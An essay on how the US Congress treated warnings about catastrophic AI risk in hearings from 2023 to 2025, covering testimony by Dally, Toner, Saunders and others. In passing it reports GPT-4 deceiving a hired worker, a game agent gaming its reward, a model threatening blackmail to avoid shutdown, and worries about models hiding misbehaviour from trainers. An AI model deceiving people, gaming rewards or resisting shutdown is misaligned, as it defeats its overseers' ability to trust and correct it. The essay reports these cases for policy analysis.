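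Dally also told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". He said later that anyone could carry most models on a large USB drive and could train new ones in a data center anywhere in the world. If so, nobody can make every user keep a human in the loop. Blumenthal did not raise either point. He thanked Dally, said that votes and five-minute rounds left no time for more, and used his later turns for elections, export controls and jobs.

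Nobody on the panel dismissed the risk of misuse. Smith asked the senators to imagine that a university researcher builds a small, free model that does only four things well, and that somebody could use it to create the next virus to spread around the planet. Ossoff, who had changed the subject in May when Altman mentioned biological agents, asked about a model that would help a fairly unsophisticated person obtain biological or other weapons of mass destruction. He said such a model would be easy to move once trained, and he could not see how anyone would police it without international law and an "inconceivable" level of surveillance. Hartzog answered that governments could never capture the whole chain of AI development, and that he worried about the surveillance they might introduce in trying. Dally agreed that the models were portable and concluded that the law could effectively regulate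 only their use.

Blackburn came closer to dismissing the larger warnings. She told Hartzog that "we don't always want to look at the doomsday scenarios", then asked him about China's surveillance of the Uyghurs and Iran's surveillance of women. Kennedy had imagined in May that AI might kill everyone, but now spoke only of its potential to make lives better "if it doesn't make our lives worse first". He thought Congress was not nearly ready to write a large bill and preferred small steps, starting with his own proposal to tell people when a "robot" had produced what they were seeing and who owned the robot.

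No member openly mocked a warning about catastrophe at any of Blumenthal's three hearings in 2023. The stenographer recorded laughter about ten times, but never after such a warning. The laughter followed remarks about breakfast food, a football tie and a chatbot that had urged a journalist to leave his wife.

### Obernolte's evil robots

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, joked about catastrophic AI risk to journalists and dinner guests. He had studied AI as a graduate student before starting a video game company, and colleagues treated him as an authority on how the technology works. In a May 2023 Washington Post profile, reprinted by the Press Herald, he said that the biggest risk from AI was not "an army of evil robots with red laser eyes". He used the image again in a Fox News interview, *Foreign adversaries are going to develop AI for a competitive advantage*. At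 a dinner described in The Ripon Society's *Obernolte Discusses the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he added that the robots came from *Terminator*. By then, he had been appointed to lead a House task force on AI.

Obernolte's joke ridiculed a claim that the witnesses had not made. Bengio and Russell had warned about software, which can do harm without a body.

Obernolte mocked one danger, but he also made a serious case for starting with others. He told the Washington Post that lawmakers cannot write a rule against a harm that nobody has specified. In the Fox News interview, he complained that a letter about AI did not make clear what people were afraid of. His own fears were specific. He feared that AI could piece together personal data that companies were supposed to have made anonymous, build models of how people behave, and use the models to influence them. Legislators can address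 those harms in a privacy bill.

He did not make the joke in his questions at the House Science Committee's hearing on June 22, 2023. There he objected to the phrase "trustworthy AI" because it suggests that a machine has human qualities. "It is just software," he said in the transcript published by Hendrix. He wanted lawmakers to talk about things they can measure, such as a system's robustness. Jason Matheny, head of the research organisation RAND, answered that engineers already use the word this way when they ask whether a seatbelt or an aircraft's collision avoidance system can be trusted.

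Obernolte was not discussing extinction in that exchange, but the view that AI is just software bears on whether AI can be controlled. It is a good reason not to attribute malice or feelings to a machine, but it does not show that the machine will do what its makers want. In Bengio's account, a system that has a goal and can plan might resist being turned off, even without malice or feelings.

Other members moved past the subject. Zoe Lofgren of California, the committee's senior Democrat, mentioned existential risks in her opening statement that day, at the end of a list that began with misinformation and discrimination. She then turned to existing laws, research funding and copyright (House Science Committee, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2024). In October, Lucas argued in *Opening Statement of Chairman Frank Lucas* (2023) that headlines about AI were pushing people towards hasty decisions.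 He accused senators of avoiding the normal committee process by meeting technology companies in private, and criticised the White House for issuing reports and orders haphazardly. He said he was not arguing against regulation, but wanted Congress to find out first what tools and resources it would need.

| Speaker | Date and setting | Words used | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Obernolte (R) | May 2023, Washington Post profile | "an army of evil robots with red laser eyes" | Mocked, with an argument attached |
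| Zoe Lofgren (D) | June 22, 2023, House Science Committee | "some have even posited existential risks" | Set aside |
| Jay Obernolte (R) | June 22, 2023, House Science Committee | "It is just software" | A remark about trust, not extinction |
| William Dally (Nvidia) | September 12, 2023, Senate Judiciary subcommittee | "science fiction, not reality" | Disputed |
| Marsha Blackburn (R) | September 12, 2023, Senate Judiciary subcommittee | "we don't always want to look at the doomsday scenarios" | Set aside |
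| Frank Lucas (R) | October 18, 2023, House Science subcommittees | "We can't rush to regulate" | A call for delay, not a denial of the risk |

Commentators outside Congress were harsher. A Fox News opinion piece accused Blumenthal of treating fiction as fact when he said in July that the future was already here. It said it was unclear which scenario he had in mind, beyond a vague sense that AI was scary. But he had described one in the same opening statement, the self-copying device that might create a pandemic virus, and according to the U.S. Senate's record he himself called this a "science fiction image". It would have been fair to ask him for evidence that such a device was coming, but he had said clearly what it might do.

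### Thin evidence and the case for precaution

Dally's claim and Obernolte's complaint are both part of a broader argument that the danger is too speculative to act on. *Are AI existential risks real*, a July 2025 commentary from the think tank Brookings, develops this argument more fully.

They argued that for AI to threaten humanity, developers would first have to build a system with general intelligence. That system would then have to improve itself until it was far more capable than people, and its goals would have to conflict with human survival. They thought the first step was a long way off, because the gains from training ever larger models were shrinking and nothing can grow exponentially forever in a finite world. In a survey by the main professional association of AI researchers, 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely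 to produce general intelligence. The argument against the second step was that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human technician.

The commentary is more cautious about the third step. Like Dally, the authors believed that AI models act only when people tell them to. But they accepted that developers do not yet know how to specify a task so that a very capable system does what the developers intended. They wrote that building generally intelligent systems would be extremely risky until researchers make progress on this problem. They wanted the research to continue while policymakers spent most of their time on more urgent problems. Their argument is mainly about timing, and is much milder than calling the danger science fiction.

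The survey figure concerns only one way of building general intelligence, and companies can change their methods. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent said the biggest misconception was that people who warn of catastrophe are talking only about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. Another respondent insisted that the current approach "does not lead to general AI at all".

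The usual reply is that people should take precautions because the evidence is incomplete. Elon Musk made a simple version of this argument in July 2023, when he told Representatives Mike Gallagher, a Wisconsin Republican, and Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, that people needed to worry about a *Terminator* future in order to avoid one, according to the Washington Times (2023). For most products, governments can write rules after the first accidents, but they cannot rely on this method if the first serious accident with a very capable AI system might be irreversible.

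Obernolte told the Ripon Society that Congress should pass ten AI bills in one year, ten the next and ten the year after that, correcting its course as the technology changed. His plan depended on Congress being able to fix its mistakes later. The approach is sensible for privacy or copyright, where later laws can limit the damage from a bad year, but it offers less protection against a system that people cannot shut down.

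At the September hearing, Hawley argued for precaution against a different danger, the harm chatbots could do to children. He asked Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot from 13. Smith answered that technology needs real users and that Microsoft could now fix faults within hours or days. Hawley objected that this meant learning from failures, and said he did not want any children to be "your guinea pig". He wanted children protected beforehand because some injuries to them cannot be undone. Bengio and Russell had given him the same reason for acting early on loss of control, but he had not pursued it.

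Precaution can also justify too much. Suppose a rule costs $10 billion and might prevent a loss of $10 trillion. It is worth the money if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than one in a thousand:

$10 billion ÷ $10 trillion = 0.001.

If the possible loss is the whole human race, almost any reduction in its probability would justify almost any sacrifice. The same reasoning could have justified stopping the particle accelerator that Omaar used as her example at the December forum. Besides the size of the disaster, people who believe in the risk therefore need a plausible account of how it might happen, and preferably some early signs.

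The Brookings commentary describes the danger as remote but gives a few signs of it. In one experiment, developers rewarded an AI for collecting points in a racing game, and it learned to go round in circles collecting them without finishing the race. In another, researchers told GPT-4 to hire a person to solve a test designed to keep out computers. GPT-4 pretended to be a human with impaired vision, and the person solved the test. More recently, Anthropic reported that a model in a test scenario sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut it down before it finished its tasks.

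These incidents are small, some were arranged by researchers, and none shows that a machine would wipe out humanity. But the second weakens Dally's remedy of keeping a person in the loop, because the model deceived the hired stranger who stood between its output and the result. A supervisor would be harder to fool, but would still offer no protection if the model could mislead them.

The part of the argument about AI research described the agents of July 2025, so it can go out of date quickly and gives little assurance about later agents.

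Events could also test Dally's claim that humans will always decide how much power to give AI. If a company's AI agents attacked another business without anyone at the company approving it, the attack would show that developers do not reliably keep a person in place to stop an AI's output from causing harm, though it would not show that AGI is uncontrollable.

The argument that evidence of the risk is thin justifies waiting only if dangerous systems are still far away, or if clear warning signs will appear while there is time to respond. Those signs would help only if governments acted on them.

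### Distraction from present harms

A member can believe that extinction is possible and still object to talking about it. Congress has few hearing days, and a story about the end of the world is more exciting than one about a biased hiring program. If discussion of extinction takes up the time, money and expertise, people who are already being harmed will wait longer for help. Casado made a version of this argument at the December forum, citing cyberattacks as a neglected problem.

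Researchers have made the same argument about governance in general. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of treating AI as though it were human, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented social, political, economic and environmental harms less visible. This argument assumes that attention is limited and that the people who set the agenda choose the wrong subject, so it can hold even if extinction is possible.

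Hoes and Gilardi tested part of this claim in survey experiments published in 2025. Participants exposed to narratives about existential risk from AI became more concerned about catastrophic risks but remained as concerned as before about harms that AI was already causing, according to the same overview. If the distraction argument were true of individuals, their concern about current harms should have fallen.

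A person can worry about two things at once more easily than a committee can investigate them, because hearing time is limited and an hour spent on rogue AI can't be spent on fraud. The overview similarly notes that the survey result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

The transcript of the September 12 hearing suggests that, if anything, present harms took attention away from catastrophic risk rather than the reverse, though it covers only one committee on one afternoon. Hawley asked about children, lost jobs and Microsoft's business in China. Klobuchar asked about elections, telephone scams and payment for local news. Hirono described false stories that had discouraged survivors of the Maui fires from applying for federal help. Kennedy wanted labels on AI content, and Blackburn asked about foreign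 propaganda. Only Blumenthal and Ossoff asked about anything that might kill people on a very large scale, and both also spent time on other matters.

Hartzog was the September witness most concerned with existing harms, but he did not complain that talk of catastrophic risk distracted from them. He wanted bans on emotion recognition, predictive policing, social scoring and biometric surveillance in public places. He warned the senators against "half measures" such as audits and ethical principles, which companies can adopt without changing how they make money. He thought the industry's business model was holding back protection. He used the word "existential" once, to say that a sufficiently dangerous technology raises the question of whether it should exist at all. Bourgon, who feared extinction, asked much the same question about smarter-than-human AI.

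The two concerns can also lead to the same rules. Blumenthal and Hawley's framework combined licenses for high-risk development with liability for companies whose products violate privacy or civil rights. Tests before release could check whether a model is biased and whether it can help someone make biological weapons. The two kinds of test would still need different experts, and a small agency might have to choose which to hire first.

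Critics who say that extinction risk distracted Congress from present harms would have to show that some measure against those harms failed or was scaled back because members were focused on extinction. The Brookings commentary describes a shift that comes close to testing this claim. International meetings on AI focused on safety in 2023 and 2024, but governments at the Paris summit in early 2025 turned away from existential risks. If work on present harms did not speed up afterwards, the obstacle was probably something other than attention to those risks, such as disagreement over regulation itself.

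### Rules that favour large companies

The third common reason for dismissing the risk is that large companies might exaggerate it to get rid of competitors. Complying with a licensing law requires lawyers, safety tests and paperwork, which cost a large company a small share of its revenue but could stop a start-up altogether. A large company could therefore gain by asking Congress for strict rules.

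Smith's testimony in September 2023 gave suspicious listeners some grounds for their suspicion. He represented one of the richest companies in the world, and he called licensing "indispensable" for certain high-risk uses. He compared a future AI model, "GPT-12", to a new Boeing airliner, which the Federal Aviation Administration must certify before an airline can fly it. Certification has helped make flying very safe. But only a few companies build large airliners, so his example also illustrates the critics' fear that only a few companies would build AI.

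At the June hearing of the House Science Committee, Lofgren worried that only about three large private companies had the computing power to build the biggest models. She doubted that Congress knew enough to design a licensing system and suggested that developers could register with the government instead. Registration would let outsiders inspect a company's models without requiring the company to get government permission for every new product.

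Rumman Chowdhury, an AI ethics researcher who testified that day, thought strict licensing would stop students from experimenting. She suggested requiring a license only when a product affects a large number of people. This would exempt most small developers, but it would also exempt the model Smith imagined three months later, which a single academic had built and which could help create a virus. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would cover that model and burden its maker. Smith admitted he had no complete answer. He told Ossoff that the license should not be "so hard that only a small number of big companies can get it".

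The suspicion about motives applies to sceptics as well. Dally, who warned against leaving AI in the hands of "a few powerful firms", testified that more than 40,000 companies used Nvidia's products. Nvidia sells chips to both large and small developers and benefits when there are more of them. He also opposed tight limits on chip exports, arguing that foreign customers would buy elsewhere. But he accepted licensing for high-risk uses and announced that Nvidia was endorsing the White House's voluntary commitments, so his position was not purely self-interested. Brookings discloses that Meta, which builds AI models, is a donor, and states that donations do not influence its findings.

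A financial motive is a reason to check a claim carefully, but it does not make the claim false. It also poorly explains the testimony of Bengio and Russell, university professors who made the case about loss of control in more detail than any company head had. Bengio's licensing rules against concentrated power and Russell's demand for proof of safety would not suit a firm looking for an easy advantage.

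If large AI companies talked about catastrophe mainly to obtain rules that would hurt their rivals, as this argument holds, they should have kept asking for those rules. In 2023, Altman proposed an agency that could revoke a company's licence. He and Smith testified again on May 8, 2025, before the Senate Commerce Committee, and urged senators to take a hands-off approach to AI. Tech Policy Press called this a notable shift for some industry leaders, including Altman.

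This counts against the theory that licensing was a long-term plan to shut out competitors. A critic could answer that companies prefer no rules even to rules that favour them, and that they asked for licenses in 2023 only because regulation seemed unavoidable. If so, their warnings were still partly tactical, but Congress also has little reason to treat their calmer tone in 2025 as evidence that the danger had passed.

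## The September 2024 Senate hearing with former AI company staff

On September 17, 2024, Senator Blumenthal's subcommittee heard from four people who had worked for AI companies or overseen them. A year earlier, William Dally of Nvidia had told the subcommittee that uncontrollable AGI was science fiction. Blumenthal's office announced the hearing in *Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation* as the subcommittee's sixth on AI in that Congress. The hearing was meant to explore how to protect consumers from the harms of AI and what the witnesses had learned inside the industry.

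Helen Toner had served on OpenAI's board from 2021 until November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned within days. At the time of the hearing, she worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. William Saunders had spent three years at OpenAI researching ways to help people understand and control AI systems before resigning in February 2024. Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist, had started a team on ethical AI at Google. David Evan Harris had worked on responsible AI and protecting elections at Facebook and its parent company, Meta, from 2018 to 2023.

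Only Toner told the senators that AI might cause human extinction. The phrase "human extinction" appears once in Saunders's written testimony, in an open letter he signed with other AI company staff and attached as an appendix. Mitchell mentioned existential risk in writing but not aloud. Harris raised the subject in the last minutes of the hearing to explain why senators did not need to settle it.

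The transcript Hendrix published contains some mishearings, such as "notify apps" where Blumenthal evidently meant "nudify" apps, which undress people in photographs. The written statements are a better guide to the witnesses' exact claims, although Toner changed the wording of her most serious claim when she spoke.

### Toner on what people inside the companies believe

Toner testified that people inside the leading AI companies discuss AGI differently from policymakers. In *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024), she wrote that outsiders often treat AGI as "either a science-fiction pipe dream or a marketing ploy", but that the companies' scientists and engineers see it as an entirely serious goal. Many of those involved thought they could reach it within 10 or 20 years, and some thought it could take as little as one to three.

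Toner told the senators that many of the same people thought success "could lead to literal human extinction". In her longer and more careful written statement, she said many company heads and respected experts believed it possible or even likely that people would be unable to control AI smarter than themselves, and that disaster would follow. They disagreed about whether the disaster would be extinction or a slow handover of decisions to machines, until people one day found they had no control over their own future. Toner left out both the loss of control and the slower outcome when she spoke, so senators who had not read her statement heard about extinction but not what would cause it.

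In a footnote, Toner quoted public remarks by Amodei and Altman, who had both testified to the same subcommittee in 2023. Amodei had put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 per cent. Altman had described the bad case as "lights out for all of us". Both had been much vaguer as witnesses, but no senator asked Toner about the difference.

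She was reporting what other people believed, and wrote that she did not know how soon smarter-than-human AI would arrive or how hard it would be to control. As a former board member, she was well placed to know what company staff think, so her account is evidence against the theory that they talk about catastrophe only as marketing. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because people who expect AGI are more likely to join a company trying to build it, and because Dally, whose firm supplied the chips, did not share their fear.

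Toner found the companies' conduct hard to reconcile with these beliefs. She wrote that nobody had an agreed method for measuring how close a system was to AGI or how dangerous it was. She called current safety training, such as rewarding a chatbot for avoiding forbidden answers, a bandaid that was unlikely to hold as systems became smarter. She also wrote that some companies set a launch date and then fitted in whatever safety work they could.

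The companies often argued that the science was too young for regulation. In Toner's paraphrase to the senators, the companies were admitting that they could not tell when their systems would become smarter than people or how to prevent massive harm, while promising that they were being extra safe. The paraphrase was unfriendly, but the objection is sound. A company cannot be sure that its own safety standards are sufficient if the science is too immature for a regulator to set any.

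Toner proposed six measures: transparency rules for developers of high-stakes AI, public research on measurement and safety, independent audits, whistleblower protections, more technical staff in government, and clearer liability. These were much milder than Russell's demand in July 2023 that companies prove their systems safe, and none would by itself stop a company from building a dangerous system. Toner wanted the measures to give the government enough information to notice the danger and tighten its oversight in time, which depends on Congress being able to act faster than the technology advances.

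### Saunders on security and control

Saunders (2024) wrote in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* that somebody could plausibly build AGI "in as little as three years". He used OpenAI's definition of AGI, highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. His main evidence was o1, a system OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. He testified that OpenAI's systems had gone from failing to qualify for an international computer science competition to winning a gold medal, a better result than his own after years of training in high school. He acknowledged that significant gaps remained. Unlike most jobs, a competition sets well-defined problems with answers that judges can check.

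He warned that AGI could cause catastrophic harm by carrying out cyberattacks autonomously or by helping people create new biological weapons. He considered o1 the first system to show steps towards the biological risk, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. This gave some support to Amodei's July 2023 forecast but fell well short of fulfilling it, because o1 helped only experts, and only with planning.

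Saunders testified that there were long periods when he or hundreds of other engineers at OpenAI could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced systems, including GPT-4. Broadband Breakfast's *Senate Subcommittee Hears Testimony on Risks of AI Management* (2024), published the day of the hearing, quoted him on this.

He also described the problem his own team had worked on. Developers train an AI system by having people reward it when it appears to do the right thing. A system that could manipulate those people might earn rewards it didn't deserve, or hide its misbehaviour until the company released it. OpenAI had asked its Superalignment team to find new methods for such systems. Saunders said the team had to work these out as it went along, "a terrifying prospect when catastrophic harm is possible". By September 2024 the team no longer existed, and its leaders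 and many key researchers had resigned after struggling to get the resources they needed.

Saunders's argument was close to Bengio's about loss of control, though Saunders did not extend it to extinction. OpenAI had set up a research team to work on the problem and did not keep it together, but this does not show that AI will escape control. OpenAI had no witness at the hearing to give its side. Saunders predicted that the company would say it was improving, and said that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time.

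### The priorities of Mitchell and Harris

Mitchell traced her concern to an incident in 2015, when she worked at Microsoft. She gave an AI system a series of photographs of an oil depot explosion that had wounded dozens of people, and the system generated a comment about how great it was. Its training data contained mostly cheerful captions. She concluded that developers were not paying attention to how their training data would affect people.

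Mitchell (2024), in *Written Testimony*, wanted the government to fund research on how training data shapes a model's behaviour. She compared building a model to baking without a recipe, because developers know what comes out of the oven but not what each ingredient contributed. She thought the research would help with both present harms and existential risk, for which the solutions were "largely the same". Her example of dangerous behaviour was a model that activates weapons while giving false explanations of what it is doing, which she thought most likely if the training data contained something similar. She thought researchers could predict such behaviour before it appeared by varying the data under controlled conditions and enlarging the model step by step.

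Mitchell's proposal works best if dangerous behaviour comes from the training data. Saunders worried instead that a system could learn to deceive because its trainers unknowingly reward deception. Removing every example of deceit from the data might not prevent that. Mitchell acknowledged that researchers disagree about whether a model can produce something that has no counterpart in its training data.

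Harris focused on the failure of voluntary rules. He testified that Facebook tried to show users fewer viral videos in 2018, and TikTok took over that market. Both teams he had worked on at Meta had since disappeared. In *Written Testimony of David Evan Harris*, Harris (2024) expected realistic deepfakes in live calls, huge numbers of chatbots spreading malicious views, automated sexual extortion, and unchecked AI decisions about jobs, loans and prison sentences. He wanted Congress to make AI companies liable for their products and require hard-to-remove labels on AI-generated content.

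Harris attached quotations from company heads who had called for regulation, including lines from Altman's and Amodei's 2023 testimony. He used them to show that the companies had asked for rules, but did not discuss the dangers that had led Altman and Amodei to ask for them.

### Blumenthal's opening

Blumenthal began with Altman's assurances in 2023 that safeguards would prevent the harms he feared. He then listed foreign interference in elections, sexual deepfakes of celebrities and schoolchildren, and voice-cloning scams against older people. Next, he cited AGI as a source of "even more frightening prospects for harm".

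He said that AI as smart as humans was "very far from science fiction" and that the latest prediction was one to three years away, although Toner had attributed that estimate only to some people in the companies. He thought such a system could deceive and manipulate people and have "a mind of its own" in a cyber war, a nuclear war or a ground battle. His statements were firmer than his answer to Dally a year earlier.

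He raised the warning about AGI before any witness had spoken, but he did not mention extinction, which he had named in his opening statement in July 2023. He ended by saying that social media had shown that big technology companies should not be trusted. That lesson applies equally to an AI that might kill everyone and to one that makes fake photographs, and most of the questions that followed were about harms like fake photographs.

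### Where the questions went

Seven senators asked questions in five-minute rounds. Several left for a vote and other hearings, and Blumenthal questioned the witnesses almost alone for roughly the second half of the session.

Blumenthal asked Toner what she meant when she wrote that her time at OpenAI taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Toner gave two examples that journalists had already reported. Microsoft had released GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. OpenAI had launched a later model the day before a Google event that might have overshadowed it, and staff had complained that the company could not fully carry out the safety work it had promised. Both releases support her claim that commercial deadlines can override a company's own rules, though neither caused a catastrophe.

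Hawley read out Altman's 2023 description of OpenAI's extensive testing and outside reviews and asked Toner whether it was accurate. Toner said one could characterise the company's work that way, but the question was how much testing was enough and who decided. When Hawley asked whether OpenAI was doing enough to protect the public, she replied that it depended on how fast its research advanced, and that she had "serious concerns" if the company's most aggressive predictions about AGI were right. Hawley then asked about competition with China rather than what would happen if those predictions came true.

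Durbin contrasted AI, which private companies were building, with the Manhattan Project, which the government had paid for and staffed. He asked whether federal officials could regulate an industry they did not understand. Mitchell and Harris thought the government could hire the necessary experts if it paid them better.

In May 2023, Kennedy had imagined that AI might kill everyone. At this hearing, he asked Harris how a company should tell consumers they were dealing with a robot, what a license would achieve, and why existing liability law was inadequate. Harris said that a licensed developer should follow a code under which AI systems "can't harm human beings". Kennedy then asked which agency would enforce the code. Klobuchar asked about payment for journalists and deepfakes of candidates, and complained that Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, was holding up her election bills seven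 weeks before Election Day.

Padilla, who had attended part of Schumer's doomsday forum the previous December, asked about a new agreement under which OpenAI and Anthropic would share models with the government's AI Safety Institute before and after release. Researchers could use such access to look for dangerous capabilities, but Padilla did not mention any. He asked how Congress would know whether the agreement was working. Toner said this would be hard to judge from outside, because she expected much of the testing to be done in private.

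Blackburn first asked about Meta's use of British Facebook and Instagram posts to train AI. She then distinguished systems that think from systems that can act without humans, and asked Toner whether the two posed different threats and whether this was relevant to AGI. Only Blumenthal came closer to asking about loss of control. Toner said companies were already turning chatbots into agents, though these were still basic. She said the agents might start by booking flights, and that one executive had talked of an AI that could turn a sum like $100,000 into $1 million. She did not describe any threat, and Blackburn moved on to Tennessee's musicians.

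| Senator | Main subjects | Warnings about AGI and catastrophe | Claims about company conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blumenthal (D) | Safety teams, resignations, whistleblowers, elections, child abuse images, openly released models | Taken up, but once recast as a food safety problem | Taken up |
| Hawley (R) | OpenAI's safety processes, China | Set aside | Taken up |
| Durbin (D) | Government expertise | Set aside | Set aside |
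| Kennedy (R) | Notice to consumers, licenses, liability | Set aside | Set aside |
| Klobuchar (D) | Pay for journalists, election deepfakes | Set aside | Set aside |
| Padilla (D) | Government testing of models, training data | Set aside | Taken up, through independent testing |
| Blackburn (R) | Privacy, AI agents, musicians | Taken up in one question about systems that act on their own | Taken up, on Meta's use of data |

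No senator disputed or mocked the warnings. Princeton CITP's *How to Conduct AI Oversight*, written by someone who attended, grouped the senators' concerns into elections, deepfakes and voice cloning, harm from AGI (particularly in warfare and bioweapons), and whistleblower protection. In the transcript, Senator Blumenthal raised warfare, but one of the witnesses, Saunders, raised biological weapons.

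### Blumenthal's second round

After his opening statement, Blumenthal asked about eleven questions. Five were about how companies treat safety work or the staff who do it, and two were about California's election bills and the companies' lobbying against such laws. The others were about sexual images of children, openly released models, the effect of regulation on innovation, and the arrival of human-level AI.

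In one question, Blumenthal quoted Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team before leaving for Anthropic. Leike had written that OpenAI was not on course to solve the safety problems of its next models. Saunders, whom Leike had managed, said he thought Leike meant three problems. OpenAI would have to prevent the theft of a dangerous model before anyone knew what it could do. It would have to let people use a model for good purposes without letting anyone use it to build a biological weapon, although users could still get past the restrictions on every existing system with the right prompts. It would also have to supervise models that might be smarter than their supervisors and cause harm on their own. Blumenthal did not follow up on any of these problems. After hearing from Mitchell and giving Blackburn her turn, he asked about whistleblowers.

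Saunders said that when he resigned, OpenAI gave every departing employee an agreement not to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed, and that anyone who refused to sign would lose all their equity. Toner pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report crimes, and that many of the practices that worried staff were legal because Congress had barely regulated AI. *Need for Whistleblower Protections in Artificial Intelligence Industry* (Luskin, 2024) covered this exchange for a whistleblowing news site. Blumenthal called Toner's point really important and restated it, saying that a failure to build safety features into a product might be harmful and unethical but not illegal.

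He then asked whether companies reward employees for safety. Harris remembered a colleague who avoided teams like his because their only achievement was that nothing had happened. Mitchell agreed that nobody is promoted for "the bad headlines that never exist", and added that safety staff therefore seldom rise high enough to change a company. This problem would be worst for extinction, because a team that helped prevent it could never prove that it had.

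The hearing included a long discussion of sexual images of children. Blumenthal cited a Stanford report that found thousands of known abuse images in a data set used to train AI, and a survey in which one in ten young people said that friends or classmates had used AI to make sexual images of other children. Harris said the AI company Hugging Face still hosted versions of an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5. Mitchell, who worked for Hugging Face but was testifying in a personal capacity, said she had not known and asked to follow up with him.

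The problem of child abuse images involved victims, a named product and a company that could remove it, while the warnings about AGI involved none of these. The senators were probably also drawn to the subject because many of them already had bills on AI-generated fakes, such as Klobuchar's on elections and Blackburn's on musicians' voices.

When Blumenthal asked whether regulation would hold back innovation, Saunders answered that a large AI disaster would harm the industry more than regulation would, as Chernobyl had harmed nuclear power. He also feared that a foreign government might steal a system before its makers knew it was dangerous, leaving two countries each afraid that the other would use it. He suggested testing systems for dangerous capabilities and imposing requirements only once a system showed them.

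Blumenthal agreed that a disaster would be bad for business. He compared it to an outbreak of listeria, a food poisoning that forces a company to recall its products and damages its reputation. The comparison changed Saunders's claim, because a food company and most of its customers survive an outbreak, while Saunders was describing a danger that might not leave time for a recall. A few minutes later Blumenthal made a closer comparison, to research that makes viruses more lethal so that scientists can learn to fight them.

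### When human-level AI might arrive

Near the end, Blumenthal said he would not ask "the 64 billion question", when AI would be as smart as people, unless the witnesses wanted to answer it. Saunders answered that, while at OpenAI, he had thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance of "something that could be catastrophically dangerous" within about three years, and that many colleagues had talked in similar terms. He thought it would probably take longer, but he had not felt comfortable working for a company that did not take the possibility seriously.

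He estimated a 10 per cent chance that a system capable of causing a catastrophe would exist by September 2027, three years after the hearing. This was not an estimate of the chance of a catastrophe itself. He did not explain how he arrived at the figure, and Blumenthal did not ask him to.

Harris told Blumenthal that the date "might not be that important". He had attended conferences held by Stuart Russell's laboratory, where hundreds of people were working to stop AI from eliminating humanity. As a sociologist, he had found it hard to decide whether they were right, but he found that they wanted almost the same policies he did: liability, licensing, registration and labels on AI content. He said these would deal with bias, election interference and harm to children, as well as superintelligent AI "being abused by bad actors".

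With that phrase, Harris recast loss of control, Russell's main concern, as misuse. Licensing might address the risk of a machine that its makers cannot control if the license required proof of safety, but labeling generated images would not. The agreement Harris described existed for some measures but not for the most demanding ones, such as Bourgon's proposal to hold off building smarter-than-human AI.

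Mitchell questioned the goal of building AGI. She did not know what human-level intelligence would mean in a machine, and preferred systems built for specific tasks, which people could test and control more easily. If companies followed her advice, they would also avoid much of the risk that worried Toner and Saunders, but Toner had just told the senators that several companies were committed to AGI.

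Blumenthal told Harris he was "absolutely right". He said the date should not matter, because people were already seeing abuses and the consequences of getting AI wrong would be so disastrous that Congress should act at once. This was a good reason not to wait for an exact date, since nobody would put off preparing for a pandemic just because the next one might be a century away. But he used the possible disaster to argue for his existing framework without asking whether the framework would prevent it.

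### Insiders and executives

Hawley explained in his opening remarks why he trusted these witnesses more than the executives who had testified earlier. He said the executives had given "all kinds of rosy predictions" about AI and always seemed to have a very significant financial interest in what they were saying. The new witnesses had seen the technology from the inside and had less reason to promote it.

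Hawley's description fits the executives' promises about work and prosperity, but it leaves out their warnings. Altman had told him that the industry might do significant harm to the world, and Amodei had warned him about biological weapons. If money makes company heads too optimistic, their warnings deserve more weight than their promises, because a warning can cost them sales. Hawley did not draw this conclusion. Critics who think companies exaggerate the danger to win favourable rules would reject it, but Toner's testimony that staff sincerely held these fears was evidence against that view.

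The insiders had interests of their own. Toner had lost a public conflict with Altman. Mitchell's employer distributes AI models, and Harris had helped write two of the California bills he recommended. The agreement Saunders described gave him some reason to keep quiet. These interests do not make their testimony false, and much of it could be checked against documents or other employees' accounts.

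The senators used the witnesses' inside knowledge mainly to judge the companies. Blumenthal and Hawley asked for details of OpenAI's safety processes, compared them with Altman's testimony, and cited Leike's resignation as support. But no senator used the word "extinction", asked Toner how many of her former colleagues believed the extinction claim, or asked what had persuaded them.

Part of this difference was reasonable, because Saunders had direct knowledge of OpenAI's security from his three years there, but nobody had observed a superhuman machine. Yet his evidence about the company's conduct also bears on whether AI could cause a catastrophe, since that would require somebody to build a dangerous system and the safeguards to fail. Saunders and Toner could say little for certain about the first condition, but they gave first-hand evidence about the second. The senators treated that evidence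 mostly as another reason to distrust technology companies.

Toner mentioned extinction in one sentence, then recommended measures that she said would be useful even if powerful AI did not arrive soon. Mitchell and Harris both argued that the remedies for present and future dangers were largely the same. A senator who accepted their advice could therefore support audits, liability and whistleblower protection without deciding whether AI might kill everyone.

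## Hearings in 2025 and the race with China

Altman testified before the Senate again on May 8, 2025. Republicans had won the Senate and the presidency the previous November, and Ted Cruz of Texas now chaired the Commerce Committee. In 2023, Blumenthal had invited Altman to talk about the pitfalls of AI. Cruz wanted to examine how "removing regulatory barriers" could speed up innovation and secure American dominance, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025).

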